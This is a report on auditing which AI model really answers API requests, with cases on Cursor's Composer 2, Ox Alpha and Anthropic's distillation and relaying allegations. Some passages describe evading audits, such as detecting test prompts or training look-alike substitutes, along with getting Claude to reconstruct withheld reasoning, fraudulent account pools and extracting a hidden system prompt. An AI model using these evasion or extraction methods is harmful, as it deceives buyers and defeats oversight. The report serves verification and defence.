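Fang and colleagues use questions at the edge of what a model can answer. All leading models can give the year of a famous battle, and none can reliably give the length of an obscure river. For some questions of intermediate difficulty, one model gives the same answer every time, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The method, KBF, prompts the official model to propose such questions and keeps those that the model answers consistently under different settings. This left between 105 and 681 questions for each of 16 models. The auditor also measures how often the official model contradicts its own earlier answers, and flags a seller whose answers contradict them significantly more often than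 an upper estimate of that rate.

In trials with the 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a cheaper price class and raised no false alarms. It also raised none in the 30 honest set-ups on which LLMmap and Model Equality Testing did badly. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of finding the questions. In tests of partial substitution that replayed stored answers, KBF reached 95% power when a substitute from a cheaper class answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models, or 22% to 55% when the substitute was from the same class. It is therefore much less sensitive than API-TAIL.

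They also tested 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of them for Claude models. On one platform, answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted the official model's answers on 43.8% of the questions, compared with 1.3% when the official model was tested against itself. None of the six platforms failed on GPT-5.4. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 in a cheap and a more expensive tier, and KBF flagged the cheap tier on five of them and the expensive tier on one. This is compatible with the CISPA audit, which found no effect of price, because CISPA compared prices across different sellers and models, while Fang and colleagues compared two tiers of the same model from the same seller. On these platforms, buyers who paid more probably got something closer to the official model. The researchers point out that a flag does not show what the platform had changed.

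IRIS, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, tests which model answered by asking for random numbers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. IRIS turns each string of random digits into 179 measurements, such as how often each digit occurs and how long its runs are, and compares them with those of known models. With 80 requests, it detected substitution in 30% of requests with an average power of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 1.7%. This average power excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of commercial models, which were too similar to separate. IRIS can also estimate the share of requests the substitute answered, with an average bias of about four percentage points. When Fang and colleagues ran it, it flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints.

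*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of the three methods, distributional fingerprint auditing. The auditor asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, then compares how often the model picks each option with how often that option appeared in 1,000 earlier answers per question from a trusted endpoint. An audit takes 250 requests, and the paper estimates that it costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for each of four models. The test separated all 240 pairs among 16 models when the substitute answered every request, but the researchers used only simulations to study cases where it answered some of them.

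Harmless changes of settings are a serious problem for this method because they can make a genuine model fail. When DeepSeek's model received an instruction to answer directly, in lower case or in a fixed format, the test accepted it as genuine in at most 1% of audits. Claude passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes. Some relays cannot avoid such changes, so failing this test is weak evidence of substitution unless the auditor knows what the relay adds to each request.

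| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per audit | Result on partial substitution | Honest endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | 200 | At 10%, power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% at any of 26 hosts |
| Rank-based test | The model's weights | 100 | No power at 10% in the API-TAIL comparison | 6% to 9% for a genuine copy on another chip |
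| KBF | An official endpoint | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | 95% power at 15% to 55%, depending on the pair | 0 of 16, and 0 of 30 with changed settings |
| IRIS | An official endpoint and samples from other models | 80 | At 30%, average power of 0.85 for 218 of 272 pairs | 1.7%, but 4 of 16 in a rival's trial |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | A trusted endpoint | 250 | Simulations only | Up to 100% after some changes of settings |

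Four of the five teams report that their method beats earlier ones, and the older methods usually do worse in rivals' tests than in their inventors' own. The figures in the table are therefore more useful for comparing what the methods require than for ranking them. For an open-weight model, API-TAIL has the strongest evidence, because its false alarm rate comes from real hosts whose settings the team did not control. For a closed model, KBF is the better choice, because it tolerated changes of settings that made the others fail.

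A dishonest seller can also recognise a test and send those requests to the real model. Someone who asks the same five questions 50 times each is easy to spot, and so is someone who keeps asking for random digits. API-TAIL and the rank-based test are harder to recognise because they use ordinary prompts, and an auditor can generate new KBF questions and reword them for each audit. A seller can also train a substitute to resemble the claimed model, so passing a test never proves that the claimed model answered.

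### Hardware that vouches for the model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concluded that software-only tests are fundamentally unreliable. They found that tests on returned text needed many requests and failed against subtle substitutions. Tests on the probabilities that some APIs return with each word did no better, because the same model produces slightly different probabilities between runs. API-TAIL has since weakened the objection to text tests, at least for open-weight models, since 200 cheap requests usually caught a different model even when it answered only a tenth of them. The objection still holds for close relatives and compressed versions of the advertised model.

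Cai and colleagues instead propose using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. When the host loads the software and model into it, the chip calculates a short code from them and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. A customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the code with the one expected for the advertised model. If the host has loaded a cheaper model, the codes do not match.

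In the evaluation, this protection slowed the service only modestly, so a host could use it for every request. The customer no longer has to trust the host, but must trust the chipmaker and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area, not what a relay does to the text on its way there or back.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a scheme that places fewer demands on the host's machines. It uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show alongside the answer. An add-on trained for each model makes that model's summaries favour a secret set of words, which an auditor with the key can count. The provider has to cooperate during set-up, and a valid summary does not prove which model wrote the answer, because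 a provider could generate the two with different models.

### FlashProve

With a cryptographic proof, the customer does not have to trust the host or the chipmaker. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system its researchers built with cryptographers from several universities and companies. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, in this case the one that produces a model's reply. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation, and the proof reveals nothing about the model's secret weights.

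The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. It cannot later match that code to different weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof with the reply. Anyone with the reply, the proof and the commitment can check that the committed weights produced that reply. The checker does not need the weights, which matters to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that keep theirs private.

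Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100 processor produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens took about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Checking a proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

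Generating the proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating the reply. The proof is also about 19 megabytes for each 1,024-token request, several thousand times the size of the text. A company selling cheap chat replies could not afford to attach one to every message.

A buyer could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. Suppose a seller uses a substitute model for 10% of requests, and the buyer chooses which replies need a proof only after receiving them. The seller cannot prove a reply that the substitute wrote. If the buyer picks 44 replies at random, the chance that at least one came from the substitute is 1 − 0.9^44, or 99%. Proving 44 replies out of 100,000 would add 3% to 4% to the seller's GPU time. The seller would have to record each prompt and the random choices behind each reply, and the contract would have to treat a missing proof as a failure. Under those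 terms, 44 proofs would be stronger evidence than 200 API-TAIL requests, and they would work just as well if the substitute were a close relative of the claimed model.

Claude helped to build FlashProve. Because its design choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic's team wrote the main security guarantees as formal proofs that the program Lean can check. Anthropic released the code for anyone to use, but calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The published test used one open-weight model, not a commercial service with millions of users and several versions of each model.

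Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding for proofs of this kind, described two similar temporary limits, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Its system handled at most 16,000 tokens of text at a time and converted the model's main calculations to whole numbers.

GPUs normally run language models with rounded decimal numbers, so a proof about a whole-number version may concern slightly different calculations from those behind the provider's normal service. Independent researcher Song (2026) raises this objection to existing proof systems in *FlashProve-Next* and proposes a design that leaves the normal service unchanged and checks a sample of the calculations. In its strictest version, the chance of accepting a false proof is at most about one in a trillion. Song found no false rejections in tests of 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations from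 five models.

Song's design also aims to prove the precision, the hidden prompt and the amount of reasoning. These would have mattered to buyers of Gemini-2.5-flash in the CISPA audit. The CISPA team suspected that the three relays ran the genuine model with reduced reasoning. If so, a proof about the weights alone would have been valid for all of their poor answers.

### From the cloud host to the clinic

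Only the company that runs the model can produce a proof, and in the clinic example, that is the cloud host. The host has to use computing time to generate the proof, the gateway has to forward it, and the app company has to keep it with the reply. The clinic would then have to check it or pay an auditor to do so. If the gateway drops the proof, the clinic is no better off than before, and the missing proof is suspicious only if the contract promised one.

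The check also needs the exact text that went into and came out of the model. The app company adds a system prompt, which it may regard as a trade secret, and it may shorten the reply or add a signature before the patient sees it. Unless the proof can cover a hidden prompt, the clinic must see the app company's instructions to check it. Even then, the proof covers only the model's original reply, not any edited version the patient sees. The app company can use proofs more easily than the clinic because it writes the full request and receives the original reply. A clinic could require proofs in its contract and have an auditor check a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

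Someone also has to match the commitment to a model's name. Anyone can calculate the commitment for an open-weight model from the downloaded files, but customers of a closed model depend on the developer to say which commitment belongs to which product. A developer could publish a weaker model's commitment under a better model's name and still produce valid proofs. Independent evaluators can reduce this risk, because a proof would let them confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer serves to customers.

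A proof contains nothing about who sent the request. It would be equally valid whether the sender was a patient, a customer the developer had banned, or a company collecting replies to train its own model. A relay that resells genuine Claude without Anthropic's permission could pass valid proofs to its customers and advertise them as a guarantee of quality. To find out who is behind such requests, a developer has to examine accounts, payments and patterns of use.

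## Cursor's Composer 2 and other products that did not name their model

On March 19, 2026, the San Francisco company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without naming the model it was built on. Within hours a developer found the name in Cursor's network traffic, and the company confirmed it.

### The identifier and the tokenizer

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that reads and edits the user's code. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post called Composer 2 "frontier-level" and set a price of $0.50 for every million tokens a user sends and five times as much for every million the model writes. Cursor credited the improvement over Composer 1.5 to its first run of continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on a large body of text, here mostly code. A careful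 reader could infer that Cursor had started from a base model, but not which company had made it.

A developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that sits between two others and records what passes. According to VentureBeat, Fynn found the model name accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast in a request. Most of the name is easy to read. The account belongs to Anysphere, "k2p5" is K2.5 with a "p" for the point, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The digits 0317 probably mean March 17, two days before the launch, and "fast" fits the quicker variant that Cursor sold at three times the price.

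Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception. Fynn called the missing block in Composer 2 "probably an oversight", and Cursor soon restored it. If Cursor had kept the block or used a different label, the name would not have become public.

The model name in the request was already strong evidence, because Anysphere had no reason to put another developer's name on a model it had trained from scratch, although some cloud customers can choose their own labels. Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, then supplied independent evidence. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* recounts that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, wrote that his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it "identical to our Kimi tokenizer". A tokenizer cuts text into the fragments a model reads, and each developer's cuts differ slightly. An outsider can often compare two tokenizers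 by sending odd strings and looking at how many tokens the service counts. Companies that train an existing model further usually keep its tokenizer, but a match doesn't prove that the weights match, since a company could borrow a tokenizer for a new model.

Du said Composer 2 was almost certainly a further fine-tuned version of Moonshot's model, and asked Anysphere's chief executive, Michael Truell, why Cursor was neither respecting the licence nor paying fees. Du later deleted the post, and a colleague who had confirmed the match also deleted theirs.

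### The admission, and what "a quarter" measures

Cursor's vice president of developer education, Lee Robinson, confirmed the base model within hours. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the launch post. Moonshot changed its tone on March 20, when its official account congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Moonshot's post.

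Robinson also said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. That figure depends on how much computing Moonshot had used, which Cursor could only have estimated or learned from Moonshot. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with Kimi K2.5's architecture, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. Cursor started its training from Moonshot's parameter values. Composer 2 can therefore owe its whole basic design to Moonshot even if Cursor did three-quarters of the computing. EU law also considers added computing when determining whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

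Cursor's technical report, published after the admission, explains how the company chose its base model. The team compared candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's internal code, on coding knowledge and on keeping track of a program's state, and also considered how efficiently each would run. Kimi K2.5 came out ahead. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, which announced the report, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the open base and thanked its makers.

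It is less clear why Cursor left it out. VentureBeat points to Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion, which rests on the idea that it is an AI research company, and to the awkwardness of selling a product built on a Chinese model to government and corporate customers. Both motives are plausible, but Sanger's is the only explanation the company has given on record.

Cursor changed its practice with Composer 2.5. On the day of its release, May 18, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) could report that it used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, and that 85% of total computing went to Cursor's own training. If Cursor counted both models in the same way, the computing for its own training rose from three times that of the base model to nearly six times. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor is now training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, so its later models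 may have no outside base model to disclose.

### What the licence could enforce

Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The modification covers commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof" and have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the K2.5 licence, as copied on the forum Hacker News, the owners of these products must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the modification dates from Kimi K2 in July 2025. Moonshot's licence file for Kimi K2 on Hugging Face contains the same sentence with the older name.

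Composer 2 was a derivative work in the ordinary sense, and Cursor was very probably above the licence's revenue threshold. In April 2026 it had more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers, so an average of $400 a month from each business would reach that threshold even without individual subscribers. On the licence alone, Cursor should have displayed the name from the first day.

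However, Moonshot said in its congratulatory post that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's training and inference platform, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks rents out computers on which other companies train and run models, and Cursor used it for both. A copyright owner can license the same work to different customers on different terms. If Moonshot had given Fireworks the right to serve Kimi to businesses, Cursor could avoid a breach by relying on that permission instead of the public licence, and would not need its own contract with Moonshot, a Beijing company.

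Neither Moonshot nor Fireworks has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it waived the display clause or whether it covered Cursor before Du complained. Cursor's model menu lists Composer 2's May successor as "cursor-composer-2-5". Unless the name Kimi appears prominently elsewhere in the product, either the agreement waives the clause or Moonshot is not enforcing it.

Even without the partnership, the clause would have had limited force against Cursor. It requires a display but no payment, so it gave Du no basis for asking about fees. Only Moonshot could have sued over it, not a Cursor customer who felt misled. Moonshot would also have had to show that copyright protects a model's weights, or that Cursor had accepted the licence as a contract. A smaller company can run a hosted service built on Kimi K2.5 and never tell its users, because the remaining MIT condition is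 to keep the licence notice with copies of the software, and a hosted service distributes no copies.

Above all, Moonshot had to discover the possible breach first. The weights of Composer 2 never left the computers that ran the model, and Moonshot found out from the same leaked label as everyone else.

### The congressional inquiry

The strongest official response was an April 29 letter to Truell from the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. Its account of the discovery cites press articles, so it adds no independent evidence about the model. The chairmen were concerned that Moonshot is one of three Chinese developers that American companies accuse of large-scale distillation.

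The chairmen asked about much more than the launch post. They wanted to know which other models Cursor had considered, and requested all communications about whether and when to disclose the base model. They asked for a list of every company that handles users' code, including where its servers are and whether the company is subject to Chinese law. They also requested any security audit of the Chinese models in Cursor's products, and asked what steps Cursor had taken to show users the identity and country of origin of each model while it processes their data. If Anysphere handed over the communications, they would show whether the omission was really an oversight.

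The chairmen set deadlines in May for documents and a briefing. By July 31, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the committees had held "productive discussions" with Anysphere and with Airbnb, which had received a similar letter about its use of Alibaba's Qwen models. They had also written to the delivery company DoorDash, accepting in that letter that American firms may pick Chinese open-weight models because they are capable and cheap and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. The chairmen announced no penalty. The consequences for Cursor were a few days of bad publicity and the work of answering Congress.

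### Two government websites and the words "I am Qwen"

Two US government websites raised similar questions in September 2026, and the evidence was much better for the Federal Register, which publishes proposed federal regulations. Its search tool for public comments ran on Qwen. The site removed the tool on September 16, at about the time that posts about it appeared on social media. The week before, the FBI had accused Alibaba, Qwen's developer, of copying Anthropic's models. Reuters checked screenshots and an archived copy of the site's source code for its report, which AsiaOne carried as *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). The archived code does not depend on what a model writes about itself, and the tool's quick removal is consistent with it. The National Archives, which runs the site, and the White House did not respond to questions, and the FBI declined to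 comment. It is unclear when the tool first went online.

The government's general chatbot on America.gov launched on September 29 and reportedly answered "I am Qwen". That answer is worth following up, but it does not establish which model the site was running.

When asked its name, a model gives the most likely answer based on its training and instructions, because it cannot look the name up in its weights. Either the training or the instructions can make that answer wrong. For example, Phi-3-mini has falsely claimed to be GPT-4. A model that another company fine-tuned from Qwen may still call itself Qwen, and so may an unrelated model trained on text Qwen generated. Users can also word a question to get a particular answer, and a screenshot of one reply omits whatever came before it.

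The answer is stronger evidence if other models rarely give it. As an invented example, suppose that a federal chatbot had a 5% chance of running Qwen before anyone asked, and that Qwen gives its own name 90% of the time. If other models call themselves Qwen 2% of the time, the answer raises the chance to 70%. If they do so 10% of the time, perhaps because the question suggested the name, the chance rises only to 32%. A reply that embarrasses the operator deserves more weight than one the operator would like to advertise, since nobody at a US agency would instruct a chatbot to claim a Chinese origin.

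But the operator can change the answers at any time. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes how the America.gov chatbot at first contradicted the president's claim to have won the 2020 election, and within about two days stopped addressing some political questions, although it still corrected him on others. A new system prompt could produce that change without a new model, and could just as easily remove the word "Qwen", so repeating the question a week later would prove little either way. Source code, a contract or an official statement would identify the model behind America.gov, but the reported answer alone does not.

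### Ox Alpha, an openly anonymous model

A free model called Ox Alpha appeared on the gateway OpenRouter on August 20, 2026, with its maker's name withheld. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, calls it a stealth model from a third party "who has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". According to the listing, the provider kept all prompts and replies but did not use them for training.

Such previews are common. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), lists three from earlier in the year. Pony Alpha was an early version of GLM-5 by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Hunter Alpha belonged to Xiaomi, and Elephant Alpha belonged to Ant. OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have also tested models this way. An unknown name attracts developers who might ignore a company they have never used, and they test and publicise the model for free.

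Developers immediately tried to identify Ox Alpha. Many suspected Zhipu because the model's tokenizer, error messages and some stylistic habits resembled those of Zhipu's GLM models. But *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported a conflicting tokenizer analysis that pointed to Microsoft. Tokenizer evidence was much stronger in the Composer 2 case because Moonshot could compare the suspected copy with its own original, and a leaked label had already named the candidate.

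In *Ox Alpha is GLM*, the search-marketing company DEJAN concluded that Ox Alpha was a GLM model. Asking the model did not identify it, because its hidden system prompt, which DEJAN got it to reveal, told it to call itself "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. DEJAN then compared texts by how well they compress together. A compression program stores repeated phrases once, so two texts with similar wording take less room in one file than in two. If C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between texts x and y is (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)). Suppose one model's replies compress to 10 kilobytes and another's to 11. The distance is 5/11, or 0.45, if the two sets take 15 kilobytes together, and 0.91 if they share almost nothing and take 20. The method measures similar wording, which a model can also acquire by training on another model's answers,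 so it could not have settled the question alone.

On August 26, Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was a new GLM and promised to release the weights that night, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. The released model is GLM-5.3-Flash, and users answered yes in *Is this Ox Alpha?*, a discussion on its Hugging Face download page. The guess most people had favoured was correct, and the model had been anonymous for six days.

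### What users lost by not knowing

Ox Alpha's users took the greatest risk with their data, although the listing had warned them. Its anonymous developer ran the model on servers in an unknown country and kept everything users sent. A programmer who had pasted in an employer's code could not withdraw it once the developer turned out to be a company in Beijing. Composer 2 was probably safer. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so its host need not send Moonshot anything, and according to Moonshot's own post, Composer 2 ran on Fireworks' platform. No public evidence suggests that Cursor users' code reached Moonshot, but the users could not check this, and a coding tool may read code that runs a company's login systems or contains unpatched vulnerabilities. The Federal Register's content was already public, and Senator Mark Warner said that the risk depended on whether data had left the government's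 systems for computers that Alibaba controls.

Cursor's business customers mainly lost the chance to do a security review. Some organisations forbid Chinese models or want to test them for backdoors, hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. If Cursor had named Kimi K2.5, a customer's security team could have downloaded and examined that base model, though the findings might not all have applied to Composer 2, because Cursor had trained it further. Ox Alpha's users could only test the model from outside until Zhipu released the weights. Researchers who tested it that way found a narrow blacklist of censored topics.

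The Kimi licence imposed no obligations on people who only used Cursor, so not knowing about it did them little harm. A dispute between Moonshot and Cursor could have interrupted the product, but the two companies resolved it in about a day. Ox Alpha's users had accepted terms from a party they could not name, and if that party had misused their stored prompts, they would not have known whom to sue.

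Buyers of Composer 2 received the model that Cursor had benchmarked, at the advertised price, but Cursor misled them about how much of it the company had built itself. That gives them reason to ask for the base model's name when the next one comes out. Ox Alpha's direct users were not misled in this way, but any developer who built an app on the free model passed the uncertainty about its origin on to customers who had never seen OpenRouter's listing.

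## Anthropic's claim that Chinese AI companies passed requests to Claude

In the Cursor case, a user found another developer's model name in a product's traffic. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic made a similar accusation as the model's supplier. Citing its own records, it said that people who thought they were using models from Moonshot or its Chinese rival DeepSeek had been sending requests to Claude. The accusation appears near the end of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's 154-page account of hacking, fraud and other abuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

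### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of illicit distillation, by which it means covert, large-scale use of Claude's answers to train another model. It accuses only two of them of also relaying live customer requests to Claude. Press accounts tended to merge the cases. For example, Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, wrote that all seven had relayed customer requests.

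According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, the vast majority to its Opus models. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges for training. The most useful part for training is the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic withholds. The API returns a signature instead, which it uses to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says Moonshot saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. One customer's question could therefore produce both an answer for the customer and a worked example for training Kimi.

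DeepSeek was more selective. It checked incoming requests for text showing that the user was working in a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed selected users' requests to Opus. In its heading for this case, Anthropic says that DeepSeek served Claude instead of its own models, but the text below describes only the forwarding of requests. For Moonshot, Anthropic also describes how the answers were displayed.

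Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, allegedly stored complete user sessions and later replayed them through Claude to generate training data. Anthropic found no sign that Claude's replies reached Xiaomi's users. The users got the model they had chosen, but their text, including names, contact details and corporate data from hundreds of people, still went to an American company.

Zhipu used Claude partly to judge other models' outputs and to score training data. Developers routinely compare their models with a rival's. Such testing deceives no user, and it exposes nobody's data if the company writes the questions itself. Anthropic objects that Zhipu gained access to Claude through fraudulent accounts and probably used the results in training.

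| Company | Alleged use of Claude | Claude's answers shown to users? | Exchanges Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Extracting Claude's reasoning to train Qwen | Not alleged | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Answering Kimi users and saving exchanges for training | Yes | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Relaying selected users' requests and extracting reasoning | Yes, according to the heading | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
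| Zhipu | Cleaning extracted reasoning, grading outputs | Not alleged | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Replaying stored user sessions | No sign of it | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company.

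*China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) described the 23 million and 12.1 million exchanges as user inputs, but the Israeli news site ynet pointed out that most of this activity was for training. Anthropic's only count of relayed customer requests is 300,000 in ten days at Moonshot, about 1.3% of that company's total. Anthropic gives no figure for the rest of the summer, and none for DeepSeek.

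### From accounts to a company's name

Anthropic describes the contents of these requests, so they evidently reached it by a route on which it can read the text. On such a route it has the account's details (email address, payment card, login location), the timing and volume of traffic, and the full content of each request, including any system prompt and attached files.

Moonshot's 300,000 requests in ten days were spread over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day each, which is light use for a programmer. Volume alone would not have exposed these accounts, but such accounts can be identified by what they have in common. Anthropic describes nearly 5,000 accounts behind Alibaba's traffic that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. After Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic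 moved to another pool of accounts.

Linking accounts is not enough to identify one company, since several companies may share them. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's other pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same relays. In a separate case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators therefore have to sort the traffic by its content. Alibaba's requests, for example, all contained the same prompt telling Claude to write out its reasoning.

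Anthropic attributes all the campaigns to named companies "with high confidence", but it does not publish the evidence linking campaigns to Moonshot and DeepSeek. Some of that evidence may be in the requests. A system prompt that tells the model to call itself Kimi would be a strong clue, and Anthropic says that Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude to work on their internal systems, so their engineers' code passed through Anthropic's servers. In February, when Anthropic first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, it cited matching internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax Ran 24,000 Fake Accounts*.

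Two of the allegations concern events that Anthropic could not observe directly. The first is that Kimi showed Claude's answers to its users. Anthropic does not explain how it knows this, but a chat service normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. If a user's next question arrived together with Claude's previous answer, the user had almost certainly read that answer. If Kimi had only been replaying conversations or comparing models, the earlier answers would have been its own. The second allegation is that DeepSeek sorted its users, which took place on DeepSeek's servers before anything reached Claude. Anthropic could have inferred the sorting from the relayed requests, if they all came from the same few coding tools, or it could have seen DeepSeek's labels in their text.

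The evidence is strongest for the claim that Kimi users' requests reached Claude, since Anthropic has the requests. The claim that Moonshot itself forwarded them is an inference. A relay selling "Kimi" could instead have used stolen accounts to answer with Claude, and the CISPA audit found relays that apparently delivered a better model than the buyer had ordered. The relay could then have sold the saved exchanges to Moonshot, since Anthropic says relays sell such exchanges to developers. This explanation is less likely than Anthropic's because it requires a relay large enough to send Claude 30,000 Kimi requests a day, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

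### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's claim. In the same publication, Anthropic describes a network of fraudulent dating apps and lists web domains, an internet address and app package names that other investigators can look up. It lists nothing comparable for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Testing the two services now would prove little, because Anthropic has disrupted the relaying. A test could have missed it even in July. An auditor who sent DeepSeek ordinary prompts, without the strings that identify a coding tool, would never have triggered the relay. At Moonshot, the relayed share of traffic may have been too small to detect, though nobody outside the company knows what it was. If Kimi handled 10 million requests a day (an invented figure), 30,000 relayed ones would be 0.3%. A sample of 200 would then contain less than one answer from Claude on average,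 and API-TAIL flags an endpoint only after at least five atypical replies.

Customers who kept their prompts and replies from the summer could in principle score the replies as API-TAIL does, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its main Kimi models. The scores would not show which other model had written the improbable replies.

Some of the people whose data Anthropic describes could confirm parts of its account if they recognised themselves, but Anthropic does not name the organisations involved. One engineer used Kimi to build a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise and exposed live credentials of several companies. Another case involves credentials for a Russian government database. Only someone able to inspect Moonshot's and DeepSeek's routing code and outgoing traffic could settle who forwarded the requests, and China's internet regulator has that power.

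Researchers had already complained in July of a lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic's dates, counts and description of the method partly answer that complaint, but they are still the claims of a competitor with an interest in restricting Chinese rivals. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that the company also uses distillation to improve its own models, and that unauthorised distillation lets rivals shorten their research and charge less. Anthropic also published facts that reflect badly on it, including that Alibaba alone got more than 151 million exchanges past its defences.

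Neither accused company has publicly confirmed or denied the relaying. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the affair, reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside office hours. China's commerce and foreign ministries had rejected US accusations of distillation on or before September 9, but they were responding to a joint statement by American agencies, not to the claim about users' requests.

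It is also unclear whether Moonshot told its customers about the rerouting. Anthropic writes that users did not know about it, but elsewhere says it does not know whether Moonshot notified them. A clause about outside processors in Kimi's terms of service would weaken the charge of secrecy, but the answers would still have come from Claude rather than Kimi. China separately requires services to display which registered model they use.

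### Copied answers and exported data

Anthropic objects to rivals obtaining Claude's outputs. It argues that a rival can use Claude's reasoning to get the results of years of expensive research cheaply, and that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to a model copied this way. The objection is much the same whether a prompt came from a real customer or a script.

For the Chinese government, the prompts matter more than the answers. A company that writes its own questions for Claude brings American answers into China and sends out little of value, but one that forwards a customer's request sends the customer's files to the United States. According to Anthropic, it received two such sets of requests. In one, a Kimi user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked the model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of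 them outside military facilities. In the other, engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau used DeepSeek for a tool that compares people's movements with police records by national ID number.

Beijing regards Anthropic's evidence as part of the damage, because Anthropic could describe these requests only by keeping and reading them. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but not whether that included the contents of relayed requests. The Russian state agency Sputnik, relaying Western press reports in Chinese, says officials fear exposure of sensitive military, police and company data to the American side, and a breach of China's data-security rules.

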